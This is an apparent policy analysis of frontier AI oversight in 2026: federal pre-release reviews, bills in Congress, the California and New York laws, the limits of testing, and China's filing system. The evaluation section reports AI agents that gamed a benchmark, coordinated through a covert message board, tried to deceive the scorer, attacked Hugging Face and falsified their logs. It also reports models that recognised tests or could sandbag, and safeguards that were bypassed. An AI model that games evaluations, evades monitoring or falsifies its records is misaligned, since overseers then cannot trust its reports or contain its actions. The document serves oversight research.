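### What a developer could argue in court

A developer challenging a compulsory review would probably start with the First Amendment. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before anyone hears it. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that an encryption program's source code was speech and that the export-licensing rules for it were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never issued a new ruling, so the opinion has no force as precedent.

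It is also uncertain whether a model counts as speech. Weights are numbers that no person reads, and the government would say it is regulating what the software does. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in an early ruling on the chatbot company Character.AI, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Courts also consider how dangerous publication would be. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case when other publications printed similar information. It would face the same problem if a Chinese open-weight model had the same abilities as the American model it was holding back.

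If a court treated models as speech, a licensing scheme would need strict safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, requires a censor to decide quickly, to go to court itself and to prove that the film is unprotected. The June order has none of these safeguards because it officially restrains no one.

The closest case to the voluntary system is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books wrote to distributors about titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court called this censorship, although the distributors were formally free to ignore the letters. A developer could compare the letters to the remark by Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, that companies now know which "tools" he has. The comparison is imperfect because officials say they are worried about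 hacking, not ideas. A company that has publicly called its cooperation voluntary would also make a poor plaintiff.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain its decision, and courts can overturn arbitrary decisions. But the Act lets people challenge only final agency action. Informal requests, such as a phone call asking a company to wait, are hard to fit into that category, so courts are less able to review them. The president also doesn't count as an agency under the Act. A developer might also claim that forcing it to hand over an unreleased model takes a valuable trade secret without compensation, though a promise of confidentiality would weaken that claim.

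These arguments have had little use in practice, because a lawsuit takes months and a company can't delay a launch that long. The only known challenge to the June export controls came from a customer; Anthropic negotiated instead.

### Is the voluntary system a licence?

The Center for American Progress and its writer Adam Conner call the arrangement de facto licensing, but the White House says that companies alone decide when to release their models. One way to test the licensing claim is to list what a licensing system normally contains.

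| Feature of a licence | The federal arrangement in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on release without permission | None in law; the June order disclaims one |
| Official examination before release | Yes, for models that developers submit |
| Published criteria | No; the threshold is classified |
| A decision the company waits for | OpenAI described one for GPT-5.6; the White House denied it |
| Conditions on who may use the product | Yes, for GPT-5.6's preview and the partial return of Mythos 5 |
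| Penalty for going ahead without permission | None in law, but officials can turn to export controls or contracts |
| Power to withdraw a product | Used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Right of appeal | None in the June order |

Launching a drug without approval is illegal, but no law bans releasing a model without review. This is the most important point and the core of the administration's case. No developer is known to have suffered for refusing a review. Officials also did not treat all developers alike, as a licensing office would. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in July with no reported restriction. OpenAI appears to have designed the staged launch of GPT-6 Astra itself.

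The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described the June order as "voluntary, but operationally consequential", which seems right. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) went further, writing that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases". By then, three interventions were public: the objection to wider access to Mythos Preview, the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the two-week limit on GPT-5.6. "Regularly" is too strong for three known cases, one of which came after release, although other cases could have been kept secret.

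"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and early July. Both companies needed an official's agreement to sell their best models, and both believed that ignoring officials would hurt them more than waiting would. The same is harder to show for the autumn, when the reviews became routine and less visible.

The companies lack a protection that a licence would give them, which is being able to keep selling a model as long as they meet the conditions. Commerce stopped Fable 5 three days after launch, although someone close to Anthropic said the government had approved it.

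*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. No federal statute requires such audits. If developers comply, they will do so for the same mix of reasons that OpenAI did in June.

### How the bills in Congress developed

Some members of Congress wanted compulsory testing well before Mythos. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would have required developers above a set level of computing power to submit their models to an Energy Department programme before selling them.

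The later bills grew out of a bargain over state law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted one national standard to replace differing state rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to join him, partly because of Mythos's cyber abilities. In June they published a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

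The draft was tougher than any state law in some respects. Private "independent verification organisations" would have audited large developers every six months, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. State laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, in return, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that the harm from its broad override of state law would outweigh the good done by the rest.

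*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the privacy group FPF, describes how the draft's definition of a critical safety incident differed from those in California and New York law. The draft did not require anyone to be hurt, so a near miss would count. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It divides developers into tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden used, would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The higher tiers depend on how much a company and its affiliates spent on AI development over 36 months (Office of Rep.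 Lori Trahan, 2026). A "large" developer has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in such spending, according to a LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*. Such a developer would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit each year.

The July bill included an emergency power and overrode state law for only three functions. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, praised the bill as clear and uniform, "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

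A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require developers to build a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such a law would have given officials a clearer basis for acting against Fable 5 than the export rules did, but it would do little about open-weight models.

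By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which courts apply case by case.

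A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 to ask for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no override of stronger state laws. ARI (2026) published the letter.

### The three main proposals in December

By early December, three proposals had most of the attention. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The third, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, is still a draft. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The comparison below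 relies mainly on Hashim and colleagues, but the FRONTIER Act's threshold and audit provisions come from the July version.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
| Models or companies covered | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | Advanced models | Frontier models |
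| Who examines them | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What triggers an examination | A yearly audit | A planned release | Planned internal use or release |
| Condition for release | No binding federal standards; officials can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Government-set standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

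The MONITOR Act would create the licensing system that the White House says it doesn't have. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the administration already does. A statute could still change a lot for developers, who would know what they had to apply for and could ask a court to enforce its terms. It would also extend the burden to companies that officials have so far left alone. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had argued for placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and thought a law was needed so that the requirement covered every developer.

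The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would fail the coalition's first test. Its supporters could answer that nobody yet knows which standards would work, and that audits and incident reports would help regulators find out.

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three bills. It alone would require evaluators to test a model before the company used it internally. Testing that early could prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties such as Hugging Face, which had no contract to be a test target.

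The draft also covers more than release. It would let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. That is a large power for such a small centre, and the bill would need a much bigger budget to be credible.

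Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. She said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

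The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators would not start work until the middle of 2028. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within three months of each other, so several generations of models would come out before then.

None of these proposals is likely to pass in its present form. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan. Their bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and he opposes robust regulation.

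### What the companies want

The large developers say they want a federal law. OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. ARI reports that by August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published a plan for legislation.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, drops the company's earlier call for licensing. It would base a national law on the state laws, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", and make CAISI the main federal body for frontier safety. According to a detailed analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, CAISI's evaluations would be compulsory but could not block a release, and the developer could launch once a deadline passed. Officials would gain guaranteed access, which they lack now, but lose the informal influence they used on GPT-5.6 the same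 month. The deadline would protect developers from a slow or understaffed reviewer, but testers who found something alarming on the last day would have no power to act on it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan resembles the SAFE AI Act more than the other bills, because both cover what companies do with a model before anyone outside can use it.

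Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The worry is reasonable in general. Heavy rules can protect the biggest companies from new competitors, because audits, security teams and legal staff cost about the same whether a company is worth $1 billion or $500 billion. Anthropic also has more experience with safety testing than most rivals, so it would find a testing law easier to obey.

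But the charge doesn't fit this plan well. The proposed wait would apply after a company had built a much stronger model, so it would slow the leaders most. A law can also exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does by tying its heavier duties to $1 billion in spending. And the existing arrangement, with its unpublished framework, already favours the biggest companies. Smaller developers can at least read a public bill and lobby against it.

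### What California and New York already require

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier safety. California's law followed a stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, although he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

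Newsom signed the replacement, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

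New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, sooner than California does, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

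Neither law lets a state official stop a company from releasing a model. The federal government has no frontier AI statute, but it has done more to delay model releases than the states that have one.

A $1 million fine is tiny for a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic, so the laws depend more on publicity and on the risk that a broken promise will be used in other lawsuits. The laws also let each company write most of its own standard. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. A dispute like this is hard to settle when the accused company wrote the rule. ARI wants Congress to solve this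 by holding every published framework to minimum federal standards.

SB 53's incident reporting duty also has a gap, and may not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, one of the most alarming AI accidents of the year. Most kinds of critical incident under the law involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe, and the break-in hurt no one. It would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe, and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

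SB 53's defenders see it mainly as a way of collecting evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, argues that legislators may write useless rules if they act too early and may face a disaster first if they wait too long. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives the state some ability to check it. The report says California still has to make basic decisions well, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also says the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents.

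### The effort to override state law

The Trump administration wants one national AI policy and regards state AI laws as an obstacle. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Trump responded in December with an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them.

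An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The Justice Department therefore has to persuade courts that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with another federal statute. Pillsbury notes that the department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending. SB 53 is harder to challenge because it mostly requires companies to publish their plans and report accidents, though a developer could still object that the state is compelling it to speak.

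Since June, the House bills have moved away from overriding state law. Supporters of an override reasonably argue that a company that has to satisfy fifty regulators will spend money on paperwork that could have gone into testing. For now that cost is modest, because only three states have frontier AI laws and New York rewrote its own to resemble California's.

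## What a government review can and cannot detect

Testers can learn a lot about a model's hacking ability before launch, but they are much less able to show that the model is safe. The June order and most of the bills in Congress depend on testers being able to find out before launch whether a model is dangerous. Several of the worst accidents of 2026 happened inside companies and testing bodies, unconnected to any launch.

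### Why a test score is a minimum

A single success in a hacking test proves that a model can do something, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails ten attempts in a row, its real success rate could still be about 26%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten about one time in twenty. That rate is high enough to be useful to an attacker who can easily retry.

Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. A better agent program, a bigger budget or a person steering the model can raise them. UK AISI found that raising the cap on computing changes the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the frontier appears to move. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That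 estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Later in the year, GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times as many, to complete one simulated attack, so a test with the February limit would probably have recorded a failure.

Scores can also be too high. In July, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that comes across the answer by chance hasn't shown that it can break into anything, so a score is a reliable minimum for the model's ability only after someone has checked how the model got it.

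### The British test of the Astra models

UK AISI's December test of two OpenAI models is the best recent example of what a careful evaluation can establish. Its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has no planted route to the end, unlike The Last Ones, the easier network that Mythos Preview first completed in April (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

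Each model started on an attack machine that could reach the network but had no login details for the network. The model's goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research division's main administrator account. The testers turned off the model's cyber safeguards and gave it no help beyond stating the goal.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
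| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Some headlines, including Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), gave a much shorter time than the median, presumably from the fastest run.

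A badly configured router gave the models an advantage that the designers did not intend. The models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether they could have got through the outer defences. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, since that model presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

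Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a well-defended company. It ran automatic protection software but had no security team watching for intruders. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in their simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. However, the models invented new attack techniques during the runs, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

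*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Two models now solve it every time, so the test can show whether a future model is faster or cheaper, but not whether that model can handle harder targets. Other tests still include challenges that these models can't reliably solve. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. These results suggest that some targets were still beyond Astra, though someone who read only the British results might conclude that no network was safe from it.

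UK AISI published its results three months after GPT-6 Astra's launch. OpenAI had given an earlier warning, saying before the launch that it could not rule out a Critical rating. That is a sensible way to use a minimum score. When testers can't show that a model is below a dangerous level, the developer can prepare as if the model has reached it.

### Why a pass on safeguards expires

A model's safeguards can become less effective after testing, even if the model doesn't change, because attackers keep learning. Its underlying ability doesn't fall. Government and private testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its launch, but Amazon found a narrower bypass within two days of release. Finding jailbreaks is also getting easier to automate. In February 2026, UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended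 systems.

An attacker who keeps trying can get past a model that refuses most harmful requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts for repeated misuse, so a reviewer who tests only the model's refusals could easily overestimate or underestimate the risk.

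Safeguards can also fail because of a mistake. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's risk assessment, notes that Anthropic found a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A test on launch day can't detect a fault that appears later, and the company's routine checks also missed this one.

### Models that recognise a test

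A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose it breaks its instructions in 2% of ordinary tasks but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the real figure. They could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but its written reasoning may not show when it does.

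Test environments are hard to disguise. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model's ability to recognise tests affects tests of behaviour most, but it could also affect capability tests if the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its safety case the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. One partial remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

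### How far outsiders could confirm a low-risk claim

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low as of July 15, 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked this claim in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

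That difference matters because the models will become more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the company's internal version, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, so someone who read only the public version would have been too optimistic.

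The METR team worked from the written report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. For another part of the risk report, on AI that speeds up AI research, METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

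More access made METR's judgement better informed but harder for others to check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Government reviewers would have the same problem, since they could see trade secrets but could not include them in any public explanation.

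### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during the kind of testing meant to reveal danger. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after six days at OpenAI's offices.

On July 8 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a given software flaw and capture a secret code, or "flag", as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some agents were given flaws that could not be exploited, and they started looking for ways to cheat.

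All the agents could install software from the same internal store, where they noticed traces of one another. One agent created a message board by naming folders in the store's cache. About 1,200 agents found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They believed that the automatic scorer would read their records and reject a flag they had not captured in the intended way, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive it. OpenAI had apparently not built such a check, and submitting the calculated flags would have been enough to cheat. On July 11 the agents began to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 took part, and many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

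GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, had just been through a federal review. The attack grew out of impossible tasks, a shared software store and hundreds of agents helping one another, so reviewers testing the model in isolation had no obvious way to foresee it. The attack also involved an unreleased model, which had no launch date to prompt a review.

The incident also shows that the records reviewers rely on can be falsified. The agents found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained such falsifications, all on a small scale. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

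Claude models broke into real companies' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, because an error had connected tests that were supposed to be isolated to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 records, found only three of the incidents. Staff found the fourth while collecting records to show METR.

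Government testers have had accidents too. UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its standard practice until it changed the practice after the incident. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In October, CISA and the NSA published voluntary advice on securing test environments, which *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the US government's most detailed so far. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

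### Models that a launch review never sees

Companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. Anthropic's risk report covers an unreleased "Model 2", which the company considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Under the June order, a developer could keep a model internal without ever reaching the point at which officials expect to see it.

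A launch review can also miss later improvements. The first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance. But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed.

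**Foreign open-weight models.** In July UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the July gap still applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027. That estimate could be too early, because UK AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the big jumps of spring 2026. Still, a federal review of an American model can only give defenders more time to prepare. The Decoder reported that when DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, asking again was enough to get it to comply.

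The June order's focus on cyber ability leaves other gaps. Models increasingly gain hacking skill as a by-product of general improvement, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so a cyber threshold will probably cover most leading general-purpose models. But it would miss specialised biology models, which may be unable to hack. UK AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard, but that users might undo it with further training.

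### Reviewing more than the launch

Reviewers could work inside the company, examine a model before its developer trains or uses it, or keep testing after release. Each would have helped with different cases.

| Case | Evaluators inside the company | Review before internal use | Repeated tests after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Possibly | Only if it covered the test environment | No |
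| Anthropic's fourth break-in | Yes, though months late | Only if it covered the test environment | No |
| Fable 5 bypass | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| Eleven-month classifier gap | Probably | No | Probably |
| Improved Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese open-weight models | No | No | Yes, but too late to recall them |

Developers began admitting private evaluators in the autumn of 2026. On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees and compared them to examiners stationed in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though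 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in because preparing for outsiders made it look at records it had missed, which is good evidence for this approach. At OpenAI, the agents' message board operated for more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An outside evaluator with live access might have noticed it, although the company's own staff did not stop the agents in time.

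The critics have a good argument about evaluators' independence. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, shares a research centre with employees of AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The Hugging Face investigators gave this worry some support. They took no payment from OpenAI and stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their drafting decisions. A law like the SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators access that a company could not withdraw, which is a strong reason to prefer it to voluntary agreements.

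A review before internal use would cover models that are never sold, such as the one in the Hugging Face attack. But finding out how dangerous a model is requires running it, and the attack happened during such a run. Reviewers would therefore first have to inspect how the test environment is isolated and how the agents are monitored. A review before training could examine only the company's plans and security, because there would be no model to test. Anthropic already conducts its own review before internal deployment, which officials could inspect, but which also shows that an internal review does not guarantee safe testing.

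METR prefers to assess a whole company at regular intervals. It tried this in early 2026, and *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR later argued that this approach was "much more promising" for risks from misaligned models than assessing one model at its public release. That is probably right for accidents inside companies, because a regular schedule would include internal models and faulty test environments whether or not a launch was near.

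For misuse by customers, the most useful addition is repeated testing after release, because that is when new jailbreaks and updates appear. Rerunning an existing test is also cheap. At the median cost per run, twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 in computing. Most of the expense is paying people to build harder tests, check how each model earned its score and work with the developer on repairs.

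## How China directs and approves AI models

Chinese companies must test a chatbot and file it with the authorities before they offer it to the public. The required tests mostly check its answers for content such as political statements and discrimination. They barely assess the hacking skills that worry US officials.

Besides approving products, the Chinese government steers its AI industry with plans, money and pressure over chips. But private companies build most of the country's best models and largely choose their own research.

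### Filing a public chatbot

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other regulators in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This requirement covers almost any general-purpose chatbot, since people can ask it about politics.

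Lawyers call the procedure a "dual filing" (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). The company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. The second filing includes the company's own safety assessment, and officials can also test the model with their own questions. An app that only calls a model already on file just has to register with the local office. Live services must display their model's name and their filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

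The Interim Measures set no deadline for officials to act on this filing. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that its model had failed at first, for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months. Officials may also delay a filing for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2025 the newspaper reported that the trade dispute with the United States had led the CAC to delay AI features that Apple had developed with Alibaba for iPhones in China.

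Chinese law treats a filing as a record, which is nominally less restrictive than a permit. In practice, a company that launches a public chatbot without a filing risks an order to take it down.

The national list had 748 services at the end of 2025, including 446 added that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By the end of June 2026 it had 988, including 120 added in May and June (ChinaTechNews, *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services*, 2026). The CAC therefore accepted about 40 services a month in the first half of 2026. Only a few of them come from frontier developers, and many are chatbots for a single industry. The list contains only successful filings, so it doesn't show how many the regulator turned down.

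### Test questions and pass marks

The detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks it as recommended, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so a company that ignores it can expect problems when it files.

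The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Anyone assessing a model needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks.

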